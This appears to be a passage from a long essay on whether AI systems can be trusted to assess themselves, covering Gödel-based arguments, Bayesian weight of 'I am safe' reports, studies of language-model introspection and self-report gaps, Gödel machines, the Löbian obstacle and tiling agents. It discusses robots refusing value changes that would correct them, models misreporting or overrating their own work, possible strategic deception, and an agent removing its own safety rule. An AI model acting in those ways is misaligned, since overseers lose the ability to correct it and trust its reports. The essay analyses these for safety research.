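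1. Suppose that some theory T captures all the mathematics that a certain mathematician can establish.
2. If T is consistent, T does not prove its Gödel sentence G, and G is true.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. She can therefore establish something that T cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The standard reply concerns step 3. T itself proves that if T is consistent, then G is true. To establish G, the mathematician must know that T is consistent. The argument assumes that T captures her mathematical reasoning, so she must know that her own reasoning is consistent.

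Mathematicians have reason to be modest about their own reliability. Gottlob Frege, Alonzo Church and W. V. Quine all proposed systems of logic that turned out to be inconsistent. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours suffice for any map, and his colleagues accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. A mathematician may also not know which formal theory matches her own reasoning. Artemov gives a separate reply to Lucas and Penrose, based on selector proofs.

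Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in his 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about equations in whole numbers that no human proof could settle. His argument still assumes that human mathematical reasoning is consistent.

Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they don't claim that people can outdo every machine. Their theorem explicitly includes the missing premise, trust, among its conditions. The engineer needs evidence beyond the theorem to decide whether to trust A.

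### When "I am safe" is evidence

Suppose a company has 1,000 programs for its delivery robots, of which 900 are safe. The engineer picks one at random and asks it whether it is safe. If all 1,000 would answer "I am safe", the answer doesn't help her tell whether this one is. She was 90 per cent confident before she asked, and she should still be, because 900 of the 1,000 programs that give this answer are safe.

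Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. Write the odds as the number of safe programs for each unsafe one, here 9 to 1. Then

odds after the report = odds before × (rate at which safe programs make it ÷ rate at which unsafe programs make it).

When the two rates are equal, the odds stay the same. The table shows what happens with other rates.

| Safe programs that answer "safe" | Unsafe programs that answer "safe" | Chance that a program is safe if it answers "safe" | Chance that a program is unsafe if it answers "unsafe" |
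|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% | no program does |
| 99% | 80% | 91.8% | 69% |
| 90% | 30% | 96.4% | 43.8% |
| 90% | 100% | 89% | 0% |

In the second row, one in five unsafe programs answers "unsafe", and safe programs almost never do. The answer "safe" hardly changes the engineer's estimate of the chance of danger, but the answer "unsafe" raises it from 10 to 69 per cent. She might therefore find the question worth asking even if she gives little weight to the answer "safe".

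In the last row, unsafe programs are more likely than safe ones to claim safety, so the claim counts slightly against a program. Gödel's second theorem gives an extreme case, since a theory T of PA's strength that proves Con(T) is inconsistent.

The rates at which safe and unsafe programs call themselves safe depend heavily on training. If a developer trains every program to describe itself as safe, both rates approach 100 per cent. Asking one program repeatedly adds little evidence, because fifty identical answers probably have the same cause. To estimate the rates, an engineer needs some programs whose safety she has established in another way.

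### Methods that recommend themselves

Besides asserting that it is safe, a program might compare its method of judging safety with the alternatives and report that its own is the most accurate. The philosopher David Lewis studied such cases in a 1971 paper on "immodest" inductive methods. An inductive method uses evidence to estimate what has not yet been observed, including how accurate various inductive methods will be. It is immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate.

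Lewis argued that anyone who wants accuracy needs an immodest method. A modest method recommends some rival over itself, so a person who trusts it completely has to stop using it. He compared a modest method to a consumer magazine that advises its readers to buy a competing magazine.

But immodesty comes cheaply. Suppose two programs assess a change to the robot's code. One assigns a probability of 0.7 to "this change is safe" and the other 0.9. Afterwards each pays a penalty equal to the square of the distance between its number and the truth, which counts as 1 if the change is safe and 0 if it isn't. The first program can calculate the penalty that it expects for each number:

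- for 0.7: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- for 0.9: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

By the first program's calculation, its own 0.7 has the lower expected penalty. The second program's calculation, using its own probabilities, gives an expected penalty of 0.09 for 0.9 and 0.13 for 0.7. Each program rates itself as the better one, and so would a program with any other number, because under this scoring method a program's own probability always has the lowest expected penalty by its own calculation. Only a record of how such changes turn out can show which program is closer to the truth.

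Even a track record doesn't help a program judge its own method if it uses that method to interpret the record. For example, a program that always predicts the opposite of what has usually happened might make a hundred predictions and get them all wrong. By its own rule, a method that has usually failed is about to succeed, so the program would conclude that its next prediction will be right.

The philosopher William Alston called this kind of support epistemic circularity. His main example was sense perception. Someone might argue that perception is reliable by listing occasions on which it was correct, such as when she seemed to see a tree and there was a tree. The argument isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, because its conclusion isn't among its premises, but she relies on perception to know that there was a tree.

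The engineer would make the same mistake if she checked the robot's speedometer against a speed she had read from that speedometer. The two would agree even if the speedometer always showed half the true speed. She could instead time the robot between two chalk marks a measured distance apart. The stopwatch and tape measure could also be faulty, but their errors are unlikely to match the speedometer's.

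Alston thought that if perception is in fact reliable, a person may be justified in believing the premises of an epistemically circular argument for its reliability, and so the conclusion. But he objected that the same kind of argument could support an unreliable source, since a crystal-ball gazer could use the ball to confirm its own record. He also doubted that anyone can show perception to be reliable without relying on it somewhere. Although the engineer has to trust her eyes to read the stopwatch, she doesn't have to trust the robot.

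### Judging values by those same values

Self-assessment is even less informative about values, because later events may never reveal an error. Suppose a robot can drive fast, making 100 deliveries a week and injuring one person, or drive carefully, making 80 deliveries and injuring nobody. One set of values gives a point for each delivery, and another also subtracts 50 points for each injury.

A robot with the first set scores fast driving at 100 and careful driving at 80. If someone offers to replace its values with the second set, it predicts that it would then drive carefully and lose 20 points, so it declines. A robot with the second set scores fast driving at 50 and careful driving at 80, so it declines to switch to the first set. Both robots have examined their values and endorsed them.

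Endorsement of this kind shows that a system's values are stable, meaning that the system would choose to keep them. That stability is useful if the engineer chose the right values, but if she chose the wrong ones, it makes her mistake harder to correct.

Values aren't necessarily bad just because they don't favor their own preservation. Suppose a robot values doing whatever its owner asks, and its owner asks it to accept new values. Its present values then give it a reason to replace them. Similarly, if an inductive method implies that a rival is more accurate, a person who trusts the method has a reason to stop using it. But the robot's willingness to change may be just what its owner wanted.

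People also judge their values by those same values, so the difficulty isn't unique to machines. But the engineer and the people the robot might injure can judge it by values it doesn't share. The robot's approval of its own values adds nothing to their verdict unless they have an independent reason to trust its judgment.

### Checking one's own reading of the rules

Developers also give AI systems written principles, sometimes called a constitution, and a system might misread them while sincerely reporting that it follows them. Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, asks how hard it would be for a system to check that it has read its principles correctly. In Young's model, the rules contain ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and constraints on which meanings can go together. The system has to determine whether any choice of meanings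 satisfies all the constraints.

Young gives an example with three terms:

- "helpful" means either providing what users request or serving their best interests;
- "honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions;
- "privacy" means either not sharing data externally or not recording conversations.

If "helpful" means providing what users request, "privacy" cannot mean leaving conversations unrecorded, because the system needs the record to respond well. "Helpful" must mean serving users' best interests if "honest" means correcting misconceptions.

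Three terms give eight combinations, which anyone can check by hand, but each further term doubles the number. Young proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but probably has no quick way to find one in every case. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into rules. Solving 3-SAT means setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause might be "x is true or y is false or z is true". Each variable becomes an ambiguous term, and each clause becomes a constraint.

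The theorem has little to do with self-reference. The self-referring part is a statement that its own terms have at least one consistent interpretation, and an outside auditor would face exactly the same problem in checking it. So the theorem gives no reason to think a system is worse than anyone else at checking its rules.

Finding a consistent reading also doesn't show that it is the one the developers meant. In the example, five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints, and some of the five let a system refuse a user's request for the user's own good while another does not. Young recognises this and conjectures that it is harder still to check that all consistent readings agree on the terms that matter for safety. Even if only one reading survived, it might not be the intended one.

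As a practical test, Young also proposes that a system cannot have checked its rules completely if it responds quickly to a complex question about them. This goes too far, because NP-completeness concerns how the difficulty grows in the worst cases and sets no minimum time for a particular set of rules. Twenty ambiguous terms with two possible meanings each have about a million combinations. An ordinary computer can check these in seconds, and a developer could run the check before the system answers anyone. Young's advice to write rules with few connections between them is more useful, because settling one term then settles the next without a search.

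### Reports about internal states

Researchers have recently measured how accurately language models report on themselves. This is hard because a model has been trained on countless human descriptions of inner life and can produce another whether or not it matches anything inside the model. Lindsey (2026) addressed this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing the model's internal state and observing whether its report changed too.

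Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recorded a model's activations as it responded to "Tell me about" followed by a word. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern representing the word's concept. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking it whether it detected an "injected thought". To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the word and identify the concept correctly.

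Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at its most effective strength and position in the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreement. But when Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", then added: "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey calls the capacity "highly unreliable".

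These rates resemble the second row of the table. If a model detects one injection in five and raises no false alarms in 100 clean trials, its report of an injection is strong evidence. Its true false-alarm rate could still be 3 per cent, but even then, if half of all trials include an injection, a report would raise the probability of one from 50 to 87 per cent. A denial would lower it only from 50 to about 45 per cent.

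The description that comes with the report deserves less confidence. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open models and found that they could detect an injection without reliably identifying its content, often guessing common, concrete words such as "apple". According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), some researchers doubt that this counts as introspection. The models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input, so they may only be detecting that something is abnormal.

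Lindsey used another language model to grade the answers. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoided this by giving three smaller models a multiple-choice task. They injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text, or at none, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". On average the models found the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. They correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 per cent of trials with no injected concept. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, since the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier tests.

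Small changes to the question greatly affected accuracy. In trials with no injection, a Llama model correctly answered "none" 70 per cent of the time when the positions were numbered in order. That fell to 13 per cent when the same numbers were shuffled, and the model reported an injection in the rest of those trials.

Zou and colleagues also found that about 3 to 4 per cent of each model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, influence whether the model reports an injection at all. When the researchers reset those heads to their values from a run without an injection, the models tended to answer "none" although the injection was still there. A model's failure to report an injection is therefore poor evidence that none is present.

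*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar gap. The experimenters induced a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and that they could still detect inside the network at the point where it formed its answer. They could train the model to name the state without error, but without that training it reported the state no more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

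### Reports about behaviour

An engineer usually cares more about what a system will do than about its activations. There is some evidence that models have inside knowledge of their own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it used information the records don't contain. But *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models about their own knowledge of language.

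*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they then did. One test inserted a short misleading statement into an arithmetic problem whose answer was 623. Both models said the statement would not change their answer, but GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92 per cent chance that its code for one task would use a function from a list of standard functions, but the code did so in only one of five attempts.

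A high score on such tests can be misleading. If edits change a model's answers only 5 per cent of the time, the model can be right 95 per cent of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore compare each model with a simple rule based only on the overall frequencies. By that standard, current models have some skill, but not much. Further training improved it in three families of open models, though tests in which one model predicted another suggested that the gains didn't come from a model's access to its own inner workings.

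*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, a critique from March 2026, gives one reason for the difficulty: people have watched themselves act for years, whereas a model's original training data contains nothing about that model's behaviour, because the model hasn't acted yet.

Models also tend to overrate their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent that had just finished its tasks predicted a success rate of 77 per cent, but the true rate was 22 per cent. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work tended to produce the most realistic estimates. *MIRROR* (2026) tested 16 models and found that they could roughly identify which subjects they were good at but did not act on this appropriately. External constraints reduced the rate of confident failures from 60.0 to 14.3 per cent.

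Questionnaires about character do little better at predicting how a model behaves. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Contreras wrote 300 items about habits typical of language models, such as refusing too often, and gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models. The answers were highly consistent. Contreras then compared them with 151 people's ratings of 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The answers matched behaviour best on wordiness, with a correlation of 0.40. For comparison, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gives a figure of about 0.47 for how well one detailed questionnaire predicts human behaviour.

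Contreras also found that on one trait, responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions agreed much better with ratings by other language models (0.53) than with ratings by people (0.18). An engineer who asks a second model to confirm the first one's account may therefore get agreement that has little to do with how the first model behaves. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that all 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale, yet most tended to act impulsively in scenarios built from the scale's statements.

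Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found self-reports much more informative in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Either kind of training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models rated their own misalignment at 0.04 on average at first, 0.53 after the bad training and 0.19 after the corrective training. Across 15 versions, self-rated and measured harmfulness correlated at 0.79.

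The models gave these ratings without seeing examples of their own behaviour. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that the training may have taught the models to describe themselves as harmful without any introspection, but the ratings would be useful to an engineer either way. They also warn that a model capable of strategic deception might misreport. The experiment did not train the models to hide how they had changed, so the high correlation may not hold for a system that hides such changes.

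Even these models' self-ratings overstated their recovery. After the corrective training, the self-rated harmfulness of the models first trained on wrong trivia answers fell from 0.62 to 0.14. Their measured harmfulness, based on the worst of ten replies to each prompt, fell only from 0.71 to 0.43.

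## Agents that must approve their successors by proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It can prove things about itself because its axioms describe its hardware and all of its initial code, including the proof searcher. Since a rewrite can replace all of that code, the machine is in effect approving a successor. Such approval is hard when the successor will reason in the same way as the machine.

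### What a Gödel machine has to prove

The machine compares running the candidate rewrite at a stated time with continuing to run its present code, which will keep searching for other rewrites. The "target theorem" states that running the rewrite has the higher expected utility. The theorem includes a time because checking a proof also takes time, and the machine switches only if it can still do so by then.

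Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. Suppose the delivery robot finds a change that would add 5 deliveries over its lifetime but also delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would otherwise soon find a change that adds 50, waiting has higher utility and the target theorem is false. A proof of the target theorem therefore covers all the rewrites the searcher might find later.

"Optimal" here means better than waiting, as judged by the machine's utility formula and axioms, given its current searcher. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but those about the hardware and the environment also have to be true.

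Even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements that it cannot prove useful, and a real machine must also ignore those it cannot prove useful within its limits of time and memory. Schmidhuber adds that people cannot do much about such improvements either. This seems to understate the machine's disadvantage, since engineers adopt unproved changes every day after testing them.

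He argues that Rice's theorem does not restrict the machine to proving trivial improvements, because the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, while a machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime.

Finding the proofs could take a very long time. The initial searcher runs all possible proof-writing programs in turn and gives shorter ones more time. If one of them would find a proof in n steps, the searcher needs at most a constant times n steps. But the constant is around 10²⁰ if the programming language has ten instructions and the successful program is twenty instructions long. Schmidhuber expects the machine to replace this searcher with a better one once it has proved that doing so is worthwhile.

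He suggests that such a proof may be easy. Doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, for example, would surely save more time than the change takes. The machine can value the saved computing time directly, but a faster searcher is useful mainly because it will find good rewrites sooner. To prove that those rewrites will be good, the machine has to prove that what its searcher later proves will be true.

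### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a paper from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) isolated this difficulty and named it the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" if it will approve the construction of agents much like itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose today's robot reasons in T and obeys one rule, which is to take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. Write S(a) for "action a never leads to a command above the speed limit". One thing the robot could do is install a successor that has a better planner but the same theory and the same rule. It reasons as follows:

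1. The robot reads the successor's code and proves that, for every action a, if the successor takes a, then T proves S(a).
2. Its own rule requires a proof that installing the successor is safe. So it must prove that, for every action a, if the successor takes a, then S(a).
3. To get from line 1 to line 2, it needs □S(a) → S(a) for every action the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □S(a) → S(a) only if T proves S(a).

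The robot could therefore finish the argument by proving in advance that each of those actions is safe, but then it would have done the successor's thinking itself. It cannot do this for some actions, such as deleting the speed limit. A sound T doesn't prove that the deletion is safe, so it doesn't prove the reflection principle for that claim either. The successor would never find the proof it needs to delete the limit, but today's robot cannot prove in T that no such proof exists. If the successor examines only proofs up to a certain length, the robot could check them all first, but it would again be doing the successor's work.

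Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argue that a parent should not have to foresee each of its successor's actions, because a successor is hardly cleverer than its parent if the parent can predict its every move. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The parent can still prove general facts about the successor, for example that its motors start only when it has a valid proof.

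The problem doesn't appear in the usual theory of rational action. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models place the agent outside its environment, so it never has to reason about itself. A robot that rewrites its own code, however, is part of the world it reasons about.

One attempted repair defines an action as "acceptable" if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable, and lets the robot take any action it can prove acceptable. This rule fails because it permits every action, including immediately deleting the robot's speed limit. From the definition, T proves that if T proves an action acceptable, then the action is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is acceptable. T needs no proof that an action is safe, although a chain of proofs of acceptability would seem to have to end in one.

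### Three generations

A robot can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let PA⁺ be PA with the added axioms that whatever PA proves is true, and let PA⁺⁺ be PA⁺ with the added axioms that whatever PA⁺ proves is true. (These reflection principles have to cover formulas with variables, so that they apply to all of a successor's actions at once.) A family of three robots might then look like this:

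| Robot | Its theory | Successors it can approve | Does it prove PA consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | PA⁺⁺ | those that reason in PA⁺ | yes |
| Parent | PA⁺ | those that reason in PA | yes |
| Child | PA | only those that reason in something weaker than PA | no |

Each generation loses some ability to recognise safe changes. One example is a planner that respects the speed limit unless it finds a proof of 0 = 0′ in PA. The grandparent and the parent can both prove this planner safe, but the child can't, so it has to reject a planner that its parent would have installed.

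Starting with more layers only delays the point at which they run out. A theory that combines all the finite layers doesn't help, because the first successor has to reason in one particular finite layer, with only finitely many below it. The layers could still last a long time. A robot that rewrites itself every night and starts with a million layers has enough for about 2,700 years, though a program that modifies itself thousands of times a second would run out much sooner. Both have to become slightly weaker reasoners whenever they improve anything else.

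### Two ways to avoid the countdown

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which the line of successors never ends and no successor's theory falls below a fixed strength.

One approach uses an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, all containing PA. Each robot reasons in one theory and its successor in the next. Suppose first that each theory includes as axioms that everything the next theory proves is true. T₀ can prove that any proof in T₀ becomes a proof in T₁ when every theory's subscript is raised by one. So T₀ proves that everything T₀ proves is true, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

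To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made the axioms conditional. Under the axioms of Tₙ, whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true if the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF set theory. If ZF is consistent, each theory can confirm its own condition by calculation, so each robot can approve the next. But no theory in the tower can prove that the condition holds for all n, so none can shift proofs up the tower in general.

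The drawback is that every robot in the line would falsely believe that ZF is inconsistent. T₀ can still prove that the shifting argument would produce a contradiction if the condition held for every n. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that ZF is inconsistent. Mathematicians have no reason to believe this.

The other construction uses a single theory with an extra symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms leave unspecified. Under the new axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the same statement is true of κ − 1. Suppose the robot replaces itself every night and installs a successor only after proving that the speed limit will hold for κ days, starting today.

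1. The robot proves directly that it will keep to the limit today.
2. It proves that its successor will act only on a proof that the limit will hold for κ days, starting tomorrow.
3. If κ is 0, today's robot has nothing to prove.
4. If κ is greater than 0, the new axioms imply that the limit will hold for κ − 1 days, starting tomorrow.
5. Together with today, that makes κ days, as the robot's rule requires.

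The successor can use the same argument in the same theory, and so can every robot after it. The theory is also consistent. The new axioms are trivially true when κ is 0, and if everything the theory proves is true when κ is n, then the new axioms are true when κ is n + 1. By induction, every theorem of the theory is true for every whole number κ. An engineer who sees this can take κ as large as she likes and conclude that the limit will always hold. The robot cannot draw that conclusion, and it is unclear what κ would mean to it.

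Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say their methods are technical and only partly address the underlying puzzles. The methods work in logic, for deterministic environments. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extend them to probabilities in what they call a very crude way, and leave open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

### Approving too much

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda for MIRI, gave the name Vingean reflection to the general problem of how an agent can reason reliably about successors cleverer than itself. The problem is still open. In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares used an example known as the procrastination paradox to show that a solution can also fail by letting an agent approve too much.

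Suppose a line of robots must deliver a parcel some day, with no deadline. Each robot may deliver it or leave it to its successor. A robot leaves the parcel if a long enough search finds a proof that the parcel will then be delivered, and otherwise delivers it itself. The robots reason in the tower with the condition about ZF, so each can rely on what its successor proves.

Today's robot reasons that tomorrow's robot will either deliver the parcel or leave it. If tomorrow's robot leaves it, that robot will have proved that the parcel will be delivered, and today's robot trusts that proof. Today's robot concludes that the parcel will be delivered either way, so it leaves the parcel. Every later robot reasons the same way, so no robot ever delivers it.

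Each robot has proved something false, even though the theories in the tower are consistent. This doesn't affect the speed limit, because if a consistent theory of this strength proves that a program will never do something, the program never does it. But consistency doesn't guarantee that a theorem like "The parcel will be delivered some day" is true. The theory with κ avoids the paradox, since all its theorems that don't mention κ are true of the whole numbers.

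### Assertible instead of true

The mathematician Nik Weaver looked for an agent that could affirm its own reasoning without claiming that whatever it proves is true. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver 2013) begins with a machine that has an assistant rather than a successor. The machine may act once it has established a sentence P. The assistant, which reasons in the same theory T, reports that it has proved P. The machine can infer that T proves P, but it cannot infer P itself. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it can already infer that the check will succeed. In a variant, the machine has a short proof that a proof of P exists, but the proof of P is too long to write down.

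Designers can fix both cases by letting the machine act on "T proves P" as well as on P. Weaver shows that this isn't enough, because the machine might prove "either P, or T proves P" without being able to prove either half. Telling the machine to ignore the words "T proves" doesn't work either. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 0′. Deleting the references to proof from this theorem gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 0′", which is false if PA is consistent.

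His solution is to add a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The main axioms are:

- If P, then P is assertible.
- "P and Q" is assertible exactly when P and Q both are, and similar axioms cover "or" and "for all".
- If "P implies Q" is assertible and P is assertible, then Q is assertible.

He leaves out the principle that if P is assertible, then P. For sentences that mention assertibility, he also gives up the law that every sentence is either true or false.

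The enlarged theory then proves that everything it proves is assertible, because its axioms are assertible and its rules preserve assertibility. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, since the theory has no general way to get from "assertible" to "true". The designers make up for this with a rule that lets the machine take any action on the basis of "P is assertible" that it could take on the basis of P.

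Weaver proves that this is safe if the original theory is sound, because the enlarged theory then never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. If the original theory is only consistent, the enlarged theory can prove that a false sentence is assertible. For example, if the designers start from PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 0′ is assertible. Weaver also notes that the axioms are compatible with every sentence being assertible. So a machine that acts on assertibility relies on its designers' judgement that the original theory is sound, which it cannot establish for itself.

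A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve than an assistant. If the successor acts only on proofs that its actions achieve the goal, the parent can prove only that it is assertible that the goal will be achieved. If the successor acts on that weaker conclusion, the parent can prove only that it is assertible that it is assertible, and each earlier parent adds another layer. Weaver therefore assigns each robot a number of layers one larger than its successor's. Whole numbers can't decrease by one forever, but they can for any finite number of steps, so the theory stays consistent. Weaver calls this system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that a standard solution exists. He also mentions the simpler option of letting the successor prove theorems but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean fixing the parts of its code that it may not rewrite.

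### Knowledge without introspection

Philosophers and game theorists describe rational agents with logics in which KP means "the agent knows P". Under the usual rules of these logics, an agent knows every theorem, knows what follows from what it knows, and knows that it knows whatever it knows. These are the three derivability conditions with "knows" in place of "proves". Another rule is that whatever an agent knows is true, which corresponds to the reflection principle.

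Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that if such an agent can consider sentences like "If I know this sentence, then the robot is safe", Löb's proof applies and the agent knows everything, including contradictions. The standard logic of belief, which assumes only that an agent's beliefs are consistent, fails in a similar way.

Ahrenbach's remedy is to give up introspection, so in his logics an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. He replaces introspection with the weaker condition that an agent who believes P does not also believe that it fails to know P. (In an alternative version, the agent does not know that it fails to know P.) This change would be worthwhile for a robot with a successor. It remains an axiom that whatever any agent knows is true, so the robot would know that whatever its successor knows is true.

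But a shorter argument still produces a contradiction. Let D be the sentence "I do not know D".

1. If the agent knows D, then D is true, so the agent does not know D.
2. Therefore the agent does not know D.
3. That is what D says, so D is true.
4. The agent knows every theorem, and line 3 has just proved D, so the agent knows D. This contradicts line 2.

The argument is a version of a paradox that the philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague described in 1960, and it does not use introspection. Ahrenbach could exclude sentences like D, but he himself argues that a logic without self-reference is unsuitable for human-like agents. He could also give up the axiom that knowledge is true, but he leaves that for later work because it would go against the whole history of Western philosophy. The argument does not affect his axioms for belief taken alone, but those axioms don't say that a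 successor's beliefs are true.

### Does the obstacle matter?

Yudkowsky argues for proof because independent risks accumulate. If an AI rewrites itself every night, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a disastrous mistake, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 nights is about 63 per cent. Testing each rewrite on sample problems leaves some independent risk every night. With proofs, the main risk is that the axioms are false, and this doesn't accumulate because it is the same risk every night. Yudkowsky doesn't expect absolute safety. He thinks that proof may suit some kinds of self-modification at some stages of development, partly because the inside of a computer chip is so predictable.

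Even someone who accepts this argument might think that the robot doesn't need to judge whether its proofs are true. Suppose every robot in the line takes only actions that it has proved safe in T, and installs only successors that follow the same two restrictions. Today's robot can prove by reading its successor's code that the successor follows them, as in line 1 of the derivation above, and it never needs line 2. An engineer who trusts T can infer from outside that the whole line is safe. James Payor suggested something close to this in 2025, that an agent should prove that its successors will have safety proofs, instead of proving directly that they will be safe.

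For a property like the speed limit, avoiding the obstacle seems to require only a better-written rule. The obstacle arises because the designers told the robot to prove that its successor is safe, when it would be enough to prove that the successor follows the restrictions. The robot that caps its own speed commands needs even less, since its successors can reason in any theory as long as they keep the cap.

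The drawback is that some things can never change. A robot bound to T cannot adopt T with the added axiom Con(T), although an engineer who trusts T would allow it. The robot also has no reason of its own to keep its restrictions. A participant in the online discussion of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper made a related point about how agents gather information. He hoped that a sophisticated agent would use its methods because it believed they worked, not because they were built in. An agent that can rewrite everything and sees its proof rule only as an obstacle to its goals might remove the rule. Designers can choose whether to build such an agent, and this risk is a reason not to build one.

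Other participants doubted that real systems would ever reason like this. One compared the paper to a study of how to keep the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own weights, from getting worse as it changes. Both improve themselves in some sense, and the commenter saw no reason to think agents that search for proofs were a better guide to future AI. The commenter added that there might be ten billion equally likely designs, so it would be wiser to wait until the real one was clearer. Another participant pointed out that people are intelligent without having solved the problem, though they cannot yet alter themselves much.

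Yudkowsky had conceded in his announcement that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but he defended it by analogy with chess. He argued that a description of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is far from a working chess program, but someone who cannot give even that description is confused about the game and has no hope of building a program that plays well with limited power. He admitted that nobody can be certain self-modification is like chess in this respect.

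Defenders also use a thought experiment about a person who exists as software and can edit her own mind. If she plans a billion edits and wants to keep the total risk of ruining herself below 1 per cent, each edit can carry a risk of at most one in a hundred billion. Ordinary careful thinking is far less reliable than that, so she would need formal proofs or far fewer edits. The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that many independent edits are dangerous without proof. A fixed program that she never edits could still check the proofs.

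So far, practice has matched the doubters' expectations. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, approximates the Gödel machine with coding agents that edit their own code, using benchmark results instead of proofs. Earlier systems of this kind built on whichever versions scored best on programming tests. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so they judge it by its descendants instead. The question of whether a successor's successors will be any good therefore remains even without proofs, although Löb's theorem is no longer relevant to it.

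Theoretical work on tiling has also moved away from proof. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* index includes Demski's November 2024 call for collaborators and a series of lectures. Some researchers would rather assume that one layer of a learning system stays fixed and study how capable the rest can safely become, which is another form of the proof rule's solution. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* starts from a 2025 result about agents that maximise expected utility. That result assumes that the agent knows its future choices will be the best ones. The newer work allows the agent to be wrong about this by some amount, and shows that the expected gain from any self-modification is then no larger than that amount. The agent has no reason at all to modify itself only if the error shrinks to zero as it learns, across all the situations that its modifications could lead to.

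## Self-trust by probability and testing instead of proof

Löb's theorem prevents today's robot from proving in T that whatever its successor proves is true. The engineer could instead have the robot assign a high probability to its successor's conclusions, or test each new version and keep the total chance of a bad approval small. Löb's theorem doesn't directly rule out either approach, but a reasoner that assigns probabilities to claims about its own probabilities faces a different paradox.

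### Almost exactly 30 per cent

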